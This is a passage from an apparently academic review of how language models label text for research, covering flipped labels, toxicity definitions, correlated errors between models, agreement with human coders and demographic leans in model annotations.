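Another way to measure the influence of prior associations is to flip the labels in the examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave models eight examples with flipped labels, so that, for instance, every positive film review was labelled "negative". Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 90% of the reviews in one dataset correctly. With the flipped examples, it followed the flipped scheme on 53% of reviews and the ordinary meaning on 47%. On hate speech, it followed the flipped scheme 46% of the time. If the model had relied only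 on its prior associations, its accuracy against the ordinary labels would not have changed. If it had fully learned the new scheme, that accuracy would have fallen close to zero. Instead, its answers split roughly evenly between the flipped scheme and the usual meaning of the labels.

That may be due more to the number of examples and the choice of tasks than to a hard limit. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including very small ones, learned flipped labels on some tasks. Its example of a flip is replacing the hate speech label "hate" with "non-hate".

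### Toxicity, moderation and slurs

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on a subjective task, using real definitions of toxicity, hate speech and offensive language, each written for a different dataset. Some definitions count only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, while others count any disruptive behaviour in an online game. This test is more realistic than swapping or flipping labels, which creates codebooks that nobody would use.

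As expected, narrow definitions lowered the share of comments the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. The definition with the largest effect changed 23% of the labels that models had given without a definition. It is impossible to say how many labels should have changed, because some comments, such as violent threats against a minority, count as toxic under almost any definition. Still, labels on this task clearly follow definitions to some extent.

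Instructions don't reliably bring a model's labels closer to the dataset's own. Average accuracy was 80.3% when models were given only the name of the task and 82.0% when they were also given the dataset's definition. The definition changed 11.3% of labels. Because there were only two possible labels, each change either corrected an error or introduced one, so these figures imply that the definition corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong. Across prompts that added instructions or examples, models corrected 34.8% of their initial errors. They corrected about half of the errors they had made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but only a fifth of those made with more than 90%.

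Casanova and colleagues call this "decision stickiness" and attribute it to the models' prior concept of toxicity. To measure that concept, they asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. They then used embeddings to calculate how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset. The correlation was 0.41 after adjusting for differences in difficulty between datasets (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62, from 54 pairs of models and datasets).

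This is good evidence that a model's prior concept matters, but an uncorrected error doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the definition. If the comment is contested, the dataset's label may be the doubtful one. Casanova and colleagues compared the models with recorded labels, not with a spread of votes, so we can't tell from their figures whether an error arose because the model ignored the definition or because the comment was contested.

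Errors can also come from the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the task of deciding whether a text shares credit or claims it. One model mislabelled twelve credit-sharing documents as credit-claiming, and a Llama model made the same mistake on eight of them. The study suggests that the overlap comes from the written codebook or the reference labels, which were the same for both models. A shared bias from similar training data would produce the same pattern, so researchers need to check the codebook before attributing repeated errors to the corpus.

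Two recent studies of moderation found that decisions hardly changed with the instructions. In one, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the social network Bluesky's policy, and 95% to 96% of their decisions stayed the same as the instructions became more or less detailed. The instructions were fuller and shorter versions of one policy, so a consistent moderator should mostly reach the same decision under both. The same stability would be alarming if the instructions had called for different decisions.

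Reclaimed slurs are a better test, because the same word can express pride within a group or contempt from outside it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model and moderation systems on posts that used three slurs and were labelled by members of the communities concerned. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered, and even in those, explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions. The convergence claim predicts this result for words with a strong usual meaning. Safety training that taught models to be cautious about slurs would also produce it, so the result doesn't show that the corpus is the cause.

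### Stronger models

Nearly all the models in these experiments are small, old or both. Casanova and colleagues tested nine models, none of them from 2026, and the codebook studies rely mainly on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Current models are far better at following an unusual definition stated in the prompt.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three recent models 1,244 questions that assign a new meaning to a familiar word. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time. Both therefore almost always followed the instruction despite a very strong prior association.

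This seems to contradict the finding by Chochlakis and colleagues that larger models rely more on their priors, but the two tests differ. A redefinition states the task explicitly, whereas in the emotion test the model must infer the annotators' habits from 25 examples or fewer. So few examples may not shift a capable model's strong priors about anger and joy. The results for Mishra and colleagues' larger model fall between these two findings. On the protest and violence data, Llama-3.3-70B followed the rearranged definitions more often than Mistral-7B did, but it also kept more of the original labels.

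Wu and Xiao tested word meanings, not annotation, but the rest of their study shows that a prior still matters when a special definition is missing. On questions about passages that use common words in a special sense, without the definition, GPT-6-astra answered 36.5% wrongly, compared with 4.2% for words in their usual sense. In one real contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names on an attached list. Without that definition, GPT-5.6-terra assumed that a distributor also had to report misuse of similar names.

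Repeating the questions did little to reveal errors. When asked each question ten more times, DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated the same wrong answer every time for 41% of its initial errors. Supplying the source's definition raised its accuracy on the invented vocabulary from 70% to 97%, while a definition the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. Definitions helped GPT-5.6-terra less on real contracts, where they corrected 163 of its 320 errors but caused 83 new ones.

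Asking a model to label a tweet as "offensive" is more like the questions with missing definitions than the ones with explicit redefinitions. Researchers often supply little more than the category name, so the model has to use its usual sense of the word. A fuller definition would help a strong model with cases the definition settles, such as whether swearing at a virus counts. A rule like "remove derogatory language" would help less, because people also disagree about what is derogatory. We don't yet know how often the newest models follow their prior associations in such cases, since the most relevant tests of offence and emotion used weaker models.

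### Memorised labels and open corpora

A model might also keep a dataset's original labels because it has memorised them. Many annotation datasets are public, so a training corpus could easily contain the texts with their labels. The model would then reproduce the judgements of particular annotators, and its answers would not be evidence about the typical associations of words.

Casanova and colleagues tested for memorised text by showing each model the first 40% of a comment and measuring how closely it reproduced the rest. After they allowed for differences between datasets, models that reproduced more text were no more accurate (the correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.19). This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for their results, although they tested only for memorised comments, not memorised labels.

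Low scores are further evidence against memorisation. Mistral-7B scored only 0.42 on the manifestos under the normal codebook, and GPT-3.5 did worse on emotions than a small trained classifier. Models that had memorised the answers should have done much better. The surest check would use texts that people wrote and labelled after the model's training ended.

None of these experiments examined the corpus directly. Casanova and colleagues note that they could not tell which stage of training produced the priors, because all their models were instruction-tuned.

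*OLMo* (2024) describes a language model whose developers also published its pretraining corpus, Dolma, which contains trillions of tokens, and a tool for analysing such data. Researchers could therefore run a direct test by counting how often passages in Dolma that contain a particular swear word condemn its use, then checking whether OLMo's labels for new texts follow those counts. No study seems to have done this for annotation labels. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of state names with a public corpus comes closest, but naming a state is not a judgement. A practical obstacle is that OLMo may be a poor annotator. Halterman and Keith dropped an instruction-tuned OLMo-7B from their harder tests because it did so badly on the easy ones.

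The most informative texts would be those that writers and annotators judge differently, such as a tweet containing a word that writers usually condemn but most annotators accept in that context. A stronger experiment would train two small models on versions of the corpus that differ only in how writers judge that word. If the models then labelled the same tweets differently under the same definition, the change in the corpus would have caused the difference.

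## Whether models agree with one another more than with people

If associations in training text decide a model's labels, models trained on overlapping text should make many of the same mistakes. But agreement between models is weak evidence by itself. If ten models all call the Covid tweet offensive, they may have learned the same association from similar text, or most readers may call it offensive too. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need three figures for the same texts: how well models agree with each other, how well they agree with people, and how well people agree with each other. Many studies report only one or two of them.

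### Shared mistakes on questions with right answers

Shared mistakes are easiest to find in multiple-choice tests, where the answer key shows when two models are both wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time, but some pairs of less closely related models also agreed more often than expected. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

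*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

So models' mistakes are far from independent. But people who half know the law are also drawn to the most plausible wrong option, so they too would agree more often than if they picked at random. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate agreement, because two accurate models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. This might explain part of why more accurate models appear to share more errors.

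*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of models and people. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for effective votes given earlier, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5. However, the human range comes from other research, and the correlation depends heavily on the choice of questions, because every well-informed forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

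A similar dispute concerns writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of its central results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Several methods of analysis contradicted the original paper's best-known example, that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. The original paper had also used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, so much of the similarity it measured came from the answers sharing a prompt. Some similarity remained after allowing for this, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real. Studies of labels need the same caution, and should test whether models' labels for a comment are more alike than people's labels for it.

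### Model and human scores as angles

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, report all three figures. Their main dataset contains 1,182 chatbot answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer on three rubrics (written criteria with a scale):

- **Task quality:** whether the answer meets the requirements of the question, from 0 to 2. The researchers treat this as objective, because a rater can check it.
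- **Linguistic acceptability:** whether the answer sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker, from 0 to 2.
- **Hallucinations:** whether the answer contains unsupported content, yes or no.

They treat the last two as subjective.

The "geometry" is a way of picturing correlation. One rater's scores on a rubric form a list of 1,182 numbers. After subtracting the rater's average from each number, we can think of the list as an arrow in a space with 1,182 dimensions. The angle between two raters' arrows depends only on the correlation, r, between their scores:

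θ = arccos |r|

Perfectly correlated scores are 0° apart and unrelated scores are 90° apart. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60°.

A fair comparison also has to measure models and people against the same target. An average of several raters is less noisy than one rater, so it is easier to match. On task quality, the models' scores correlated at 0.519 with the average of all three people but at only 0.418 with individual people. One person's scores correlated with another's at 0.474, so using the average for the models alone would make them look better than people. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore set aside each of the three people in turn, averaged the other two, and measured how far that person and each model were from the average.

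| Rubric | Model–model correlation | Model–person correlation | Person–person correlation | Models' angle | Held-out person's angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 60.7° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 75.4° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 73.1° | 63.8° |

On the two subjective rubrics, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did. But they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. If both groups had been judging the same underlying quality, each with its own random noise, the model–person correlation should also have been about 0.36. The models therefore shared something that the people did not, as the convergence claim predicts.

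However, a correlation of 0.35 is too low to show that the models settled on one judgement. The models agreed with each other most on task quality, where they also came closest to people. The labels "subjective" and "objective" are debatable too. Whether an answer contains unsupported claims is largely a factual question, and judging whether a sentence sounds natural in Odia takes a good command of Odia. The models' weak language skills may explain some of the gap between model–model and model–person correlations. That gap varied greatly between languages, with model–model correlations higher by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

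### How much of the human scores the models could predict

Mukherjee and colleagues also used ridge regression to test how well all the models' scores together could predict the average human score. This method finds the weighted combination that best predicts the human average while discouraging extreme weights. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the answers and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The combination left 55% of the variance in human scores unexplained on task quality and about 80% on each of the subjective rubrics. In a separate dataset of 405 health answers, which 14 models scored for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, it left essentially 100% unexplained.

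These figures overstate what the models missed, because an average of three people contains noise of its own. If two people's scores correlate at r, the share of variance in a three-person average that reflects their common judgement is:

3r ÷ (1 + 2r)

This comes to 73% for task quality and about 63% for the two subjective rubrics, so even a perfect predictor of the raters' common judgement would leave 27% and about 37% unexplained. By this estimate, the models captured about 60% of what was predictable on task quality and about a third on the subjective rubrics. The released ratings for the health answers don't identify which of the 15 annotators gave them, so we can't make the same correction there, and noisy human ratings may account for much of the 100%.

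Averaging more models helped, but by less each time. On linguistic acceptability, the angle fell from 75.4° for one model to 67.6° for five. The researchers extrapolate to a limit of 66.5° for an unlimited number of similar models, slightly wider than the 64.4° for a single person. On hallucinations, the limit is 64.6°, against 63.8° for one person. These margins are small for an extrapolation from five models, but the comparison favours the models because it sets a pooled average against one person. On task quality, two models were enough to beat a single person.

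The health data show most clearly that models can agree more with each other than with people. When models chose the better of two answers, their chance-adjusted agreement was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The three pairs of models with the most similar scores each came from different developers, which fits overlapping training text better than a style specific to one company. But the average similarity between models' scores was only 0.16 (1 would mean identical patterns), so most models scored quite differently from each other. Fine-tuning three of the models on human ratings widened the range of scores they used, but the angle stayed at 87° to 88°.

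Mukherjee and colleagues say the gap between rubrics could be due to noisy labels, ambiguous answers or differences in how familiar the material was from pretraining, but they do not claim to have found the cause.

### Reactions to persuasive arguments

The gap between model–model and model–person agreement is also large for personal reactions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges, and award a mark to replies that change their mind. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had earned the mark. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

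The models' chance-adjusted agreement with the posters (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half the replies had succeeded, these values mean the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between models was higher, ranging from 0.190 to 0.548.

There is no figure here for agreement between people. Each label records how one poster reacted, and other people who read only the post and the reply might predict that reaction as badly as the models did. A reply also counted as a failure if it persuaded the poster only after further discussion. The models may have agreed with each other because they were all judging whether the argument was good rather than whether it persuaded the poster.

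The models didn't all agree with one another either. Their error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies as persuasive and GLM-4.7 about 33%. This pair had the lowest kappa, 0.190, but the maximum possible with such different acceptance rates is only about 0.22. Gemini must have accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM accepted. The two models seem to rank replies in much the same way but use different thresholds for calling a reply persuasive.

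The models' threshold for accepting a reply also changed with the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. The labels therefore did not depend on the replies' wording alone.

The shared ranking differed from the human one in some respects. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Purely emotional replies, which made up only 1% of all replies, persuaded 42% of posters and, on average, 24% of models.

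### Shared observations, different priorities

Models may agree only partially because they detect the same features of a text but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of chatbot answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and specificity. Even when two models chose different answers overall, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 models split 11 to 8 over which home workout plan was better, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific.

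The researchers then estimated the weight of each attribute in each model's overall choices. These weights correlated at 0.61 on average between pairs of models. Estimates for the same model from separate halves of the data matched far more closely, with a reliability of at least 0.91, so the differences between models were not just noise.

Similar training text might likewise lead all the models to detect that the Covid tweet contains a swear word and insults nobody, but they could still label it differently because they give those facts different weight.

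Training text isn't needed to explain the pattern, since seven people who judged 23 selected cases also agreed more on attribute comparisons (92%) than on overall choices (62%). The 85.9% is somewhat inflated, because Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only if each model gave the same answer with the two responses in either order, which removes many close calls. They also left out two models with a severe bias towards one position.

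### Fourteen political science studies

The strongest evidence that models don't agree with one another more than with people comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who had 13 models and three PhD students label texts from 14 political science studies. All the coders used the same codebooks, and they did not discuss difficult cases. Agreement ranged from almost total on negative campaigning to no better than chance on emotive rhetoric in parliament.

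In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average agreement with each other was 0.61 after adjusting for chance. Agreement between the coders and each model was between 0.47 and 0.64, except for Mistral-7B, the oldest model. In the other seven studies, the coders' average agreement with each other was only 0.28, and their agreement with those same models was between 0.29 and 0.44. So the models generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

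Nakamura and colleagues then held out one coder at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the held-out coder's label on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones, compared with 81% and 65% in the less reliable studies.

With only two possible labels, when two coders disagree, the third coder's label is always the majority label. The 66% therefore means that the models gave the majority label on about two thirds of the split texts, as would be expected from picking one of the three coders' labels at random. On this evidence, the models behaved like additional coders, since a model that always gave the majority label would have scored 100%.

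Because the coders were also the researchers, the team ran several checks with other people. On one additional study, using its original codebook, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the six original coders at about 0.44, close to the 0.45 agreement among those coders. Five subject experts also labelled some texts from two of the 14 studies. They agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time on texts where the models agreed least, so even experts had difficulty with the texts that divided the models.

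The researchers also recruited 165 Americans online, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study. Half of these were the texts the models had disagreed on most. The crowd's agreement with the three coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models agreed with the coders more than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 studies. Members of the crowd also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided the models. Their disagreement averaged 0.38 on those texts, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, and 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most.

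### What the new codebook changed

Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a study of American advisers in Cold War crises, in which coders decided whether a statement concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They clarified the definitions, specified what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Agreement among the coders rose sharply, and several recent models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

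The coders' improvement may overstate the effect of the new rules, because they had written those rules and had already labelled the same texts once. The crowd workers are a cleaner test, since separate groups used the old and new versions. Disagreement among the crowd workers fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Their agreement with the coders rose from 60% to 66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

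This result is consistent with careful reading, but it comes from a single study, and better rules could mostly settle the question in that study.

### Agreement between models when the rules are vague

Nakamura and colleagues compare model–person agreement with person–person agreement, but their claim that models and people are equivalent also depends on how much models agree with each other. Their disagreement scores allow a rough calculation of all three rates. In the more reliable studies, two models gave the same label to about 88% of texts, a model and a human coder to about 86%, and two human coders to about 87%. In the less reliable studies, two models agreed on about 85% of texts, a model and a human coder on a little under 80%, and two human coders on about 75%.

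The models agreed with one another more than with people, but only in the studies where people found the codebook hard to apply. Where the rules left gaps, three people may each have adopted their own rule, while 13 models mostly adopted the same one. The texts for emotive rhetoric, for example, included routine parliamentary thanks and praise, which a coder could reasonably count or ignore. The convergence claim predicts such agreement among models, though the effect here is modest and could equally come from similar post-training.

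The models did not share all their errors, either. Taking their majority vote raised agreement with individual coders by 0.07, which would not have happened if they had all made the same mistakes. Taking the coders' majority vote raised agreement with individual models by 0.08.

### Why the studies reach different answers

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the political science coders and models applied the same written rule, whereas Chen and colleagues asked models to guess a stranger's reaction without one. A rule gives people and models a common basis for their labels. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset. Agreement between models and people reached 88% of the human level on task quality, where raters could check the answer against the requirements.

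Rules can't be the whole explanation, because human agreement was weak both in the less reliable political science studies and on the two subjective Indian-language rubrics, yet the models matched it only in the political science studies. The two projects used different statistics, languages and models, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

Agreement probably also depends on which people a model is compared with. A model could match three similarly trained coders without matching the public. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the crowd's lower agreement with the coders to a lack of training and attention, but some of the disagreement could come from different, reasonable readings of the texts. Measuring agreement with the coders can't distinguish these explanations. The coders' views may also be closer to those of the groups that models tend to resemble.

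Finally, models and people can be divided over the same texts without being divided in the same way. The disagreement score, like the variance measure described earlier, does not show which side is larger. Pools of models labelling natural language inference showed how much the models' divisions can differ from people's. In the political science studies, the models did side with the coders' majority on two thirds of split texts, but with only three coders, a 2–1 vote is a poor estimate of how a larger group would divide.

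### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to use model disagreement without deciding which side is right. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of N texts belong to a category. Let Yᵢ be 1 if text i has the label "yes" and 0 otherwise, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. Counting every ambiguous text as "no" gives the lowest possible share, and counting every one as "yes" gives the highest:

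lowest = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ

highest = (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

If 20 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 30 of the other 80 are "yes", the share lies between 30% and 50%.

Checking every text for ambiguity would be expensive, so the researcher uses disagreement between models as a first guess, Âᵢ, and reviews a random sample by hand. If each text has a probability π of review, and Sᵢ is 1 for reviewed texts and 0 for the rest, the corrected value is:

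Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ/π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ)

Suppose the models flag 100 of 1,000 texts as ambiguous, and the researcher reviews a random tenth of the collection, finding 8 ambiguous texts that the models had not flagged and 2 flagged texts that are clear. Each of these represents ten texts, so the estimated number of ambiguous texts is 100 + 80 − 20 = 160, and the highest and lowest shares are 16 percentage points apart.

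The random review matters because the models share the habits described above. If they all call a contested comment "offensive", it goes unflagged, and relying on the models alone would give bounds that are too narrow. The review corrects for this on average, provided the reviewers recognise that another reading is defensible. But the method treats an ambiguous text as having no defined label, so it cannot recover a split in opinion, such as 60% of people calling the comment offensive and 40% disagreeing.

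## Which annotators the model's labels resemble

If a model's labels reflect one social group's view, the model should agree with that group more than with others on most datasets. If the labels instead reflect the majority label, the model should agree most with the annotators who usually agree with the majority. Researchers can check both predictions on datasets that record who gave each label.

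### Early comparisons with social groups

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had volunteers from 87 countries rate 300 everyday actions for social acceptability and 300 statements for hate speech. They averaged each group's ratings of each text and correlated the averages with models' labels. They concluded that models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. On acceptability, GPT-4's correlation was 0.74 with people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.47 with people from Latin America, but it was also 0.74 for a group of East Asian countries.

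Unequal numbers of raters could produce much of the Latin American gap. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 acceptability ratings, or about 28 per action, while Latin America supplied 281, or about one per action. The larger average is less noisy and therefore easier to match. Suppose GPT-4 correlated at 0.47 with any one person from either group, and two people from English-speaking countries correlated at 0.5, which is close to the agreement that Santy and colleagues report for them. GPT-4's correlation with the average of 28 people would then be:

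0.47 × √28 ÷ √(1 + 27 × 0.5) ≈ 0.65

About two thirds of the gap would appear even if GPT-4 resembled individuals in both groups equally. But noise can't explain the East Asian result, because that group supplied fewer than two ratings per action.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. The questions asked for opinions, on topics such as gun rights, rather than labels, but the study distinguished a group's most common answer from its full spread of answers. The table shows how closely two OpenAI models matched four of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1 (a perfect match).

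| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model was closer to poorer people than to richer ones, while the post-trained model was closer to richer people. The post-trained model was also closer to liberals than to the very conservative, by a wider margin than the base model. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's post-trained models resemble the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI project. This suggests that post-training is a source of the lean, although OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

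But the post-trained model was further than the base model from all four groups, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and on contentious topics that answer tended to be the most common one among liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which no group of real Democrats would. The model had a liberal lean, but it did not reproduce the spread of opinion among liberals. (The base model's higher scores may partly reflect vague answers, as in the survey comparisons described earlier.)

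The lean also varied by topic. On religion, even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives.

### Small gaps that change with the dataset

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested the group account on annotation. They collected 75,223 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using three prompts for each of four datasets. Two datasets covered toxicity. The other two, on offensiveness and politeness, came from POPQUORN, a collection with annotators recruited to resemble the American population. The researchers recorded whether each human label matched the model's, then used regression to see which annotator characteristics predicted a match.

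The differences between groups were small. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with a group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 seems to mean no lean either way. The group the models agreed with more also changed between datasets. The models agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness but more with non-White annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. They agreed more with men on the other toxicity dataset but tended to agree less with men on politeness. A model that had adopted one group's view should agree more with that group across datasets.

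Within each dataset, the three models generally leaned the same way. Brown and colleagues infer that the lean comes from the task or the particular annotators, rather than from a general bias in the models. The convergence claim would also predict this shared lean, because if three models give nearly the same labels, they will be closer to the same group of annotators within each dataset, even if that group differs between datasets.

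The level of disagreement among the human annotators predicted whether the model's label matched an annotator's far better than any demographic characteristic did. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because no single label can match everyone when annotators disagree. The result therefore doesn't show that models and people find the same texts difficult, although Nakamura and colleagues have better evidence that they do.

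Brown and colleagues compared White annotators with everyone else, which could hide differences among the other groups. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, kept ethnic groups separate in five datasets with 219,359 labels for offensiveness or hate speech. The only difference consistent across all five was that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash matched Black annotators less well than White ones. But gender and ethnicity together explained very little of whether a model matched a given label (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the text's difficulty, the annotator's strictness and the annotator's closeness to their own group's average raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213.

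Annotators who tended to find texts more offensive than others did matched the models more often. So on this task, models may resemble strict annotators of every background rather than one demographic group. That would fit Pavlovic and Poesio's finding that GPT-3.5's errors leaned towards false alarms.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) found that labels from GPT-4o and Claude were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings. The gap was 0.19 to 0.22 points on POPQUORN's five-point offensiveness scale and 0.14 to 0.15 points on politeness. Gender made no significant difference. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of an annotator's age, so a 40-year age difference could produce a larger gap than race did. Demographics again explained little of the variation,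 and neither model had a clear default persona.

The largest recent study, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared whole distributions. It read the token probabilities of 23 open-weight models for each point on a five-point scale, on two POPQUORN tasks and a set of tweets that people had rated for intimacy. It then calculated how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into a group's:

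similarity = 1 − (1/4) Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Here Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of the model's and the group's ratings at or below point k, and the sum runs over the first four points. On average, base models were closer to White annotators than to Black annotators by 0.089, and post-trained models by 0.047. The post-trained gap is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one point (0.047 × 4), which is close to the gap that Schäfer and colleagues found. Differences between men and women were below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most post-trained models were closest to the youngest, so post-training may change which group a model resembles.

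These four studies are less independent than they look, because they all used POPQUORN. Its offensiveness labels came from 262 people, 65 of them non-White. Because about three quarters of the annotators were White, the majority label will usually be the one most White annotators chose, and a model that followed the majority would appear to follow them. The gap in Alipour and colleagues' other four datasets is therefore important evidence that the gap is not limited to POPQUORN. But a consistent gap of this size is far from what we would expect if models had simply adopted White annotators' judgements.

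### What a small gap can hide

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern" when models annotate data. Their results are evidence against a strong preference for one group but don't show that a model represents any group well.

Suppose two groups both split 60–40 towards "offensive" on every text. A fair model labels each text "offensive" on a random 60% of runs, which reproduces the spread of views in both groups. A second model always answers "offensive", which leaves out the views of 40% of each group. The gap between groups is zero for both models. As in the earlier example of scoring by accuracy, the second model matches individual annotators more often than the fair one.

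Differences between groups can also cancel out. In the next example, the groups disagree strongly about every text, but in opposite directions on the two halves of the dataset:

| Texts | Group A says "offensive" | Group B says "offensive" | Model's label | Match with A | Match with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 40% | Offensive | 80% | 40% |
| Second half | 40% | 80% | Offensive | 40% | 80% |
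| All texts | 60% | 60% | Always offensive | 60% | 60% |

The model's labels differ from those of most group B annotators on half the texts and from those of most group A annotators on the other half, so a regression with one overall effect for group membership would show no bias.

Conversely, a model can score as more similar to one group than another even when both have the same average view. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Two men chose the second point on the scale and two the third. Two women chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. Both groups had the same average rating, but the women were much more divided. If a model put all its probability on the second point, its similarity would be 0.875 to the men and 0.625 to the women. A researcher who saw only those two scores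 might conclude that the model shared the men's view, when it had only failed to reproduce the women's disagreement.

Post-trained models are especially prone to this because they concentrate their probability on fewer answers. On a scale where 0 means a single answer and 1 an even spread, the entropy of their labels averaged 0.274 in this study, compared with 0.919 for base models. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also checked whether each model's most likely rating was the group's most common one, and repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators per group. The order of the groups stayed mostly the same, though the gaps were smaller when the groups were equal in size.

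### Labels that no annotator chose

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's label a ghost prediction if none of the text's annotators chose it. Such a label can't be the majority label or the view of any group among those annotators. The paper counts ghost predictions for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets that people had rated for hate speech, acceptability, offensiveness or violence.

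The rate of ghost predictions depends heavily on the number of annotators. In the offensiveness dataset, about 32 people rated each comment and used 92% of the available ratings on average, so a random label would be a ghost prediction only 8% of the time. In the violence dataset, with about six people per text, the figure would be 65%. A ghost prediction may also match the view of a real minority that the sample missed. If 10% of people would choose a rating, there is a 53% chance that none of six random annotators will choose it.

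The larger models were less confident than the smaller ones overall, but more confident when they gave a label that no annotator had chosen. The majority-label account can't explain confidence in such labels, but a strong association from training or a misunderstanding of the rating scale could.

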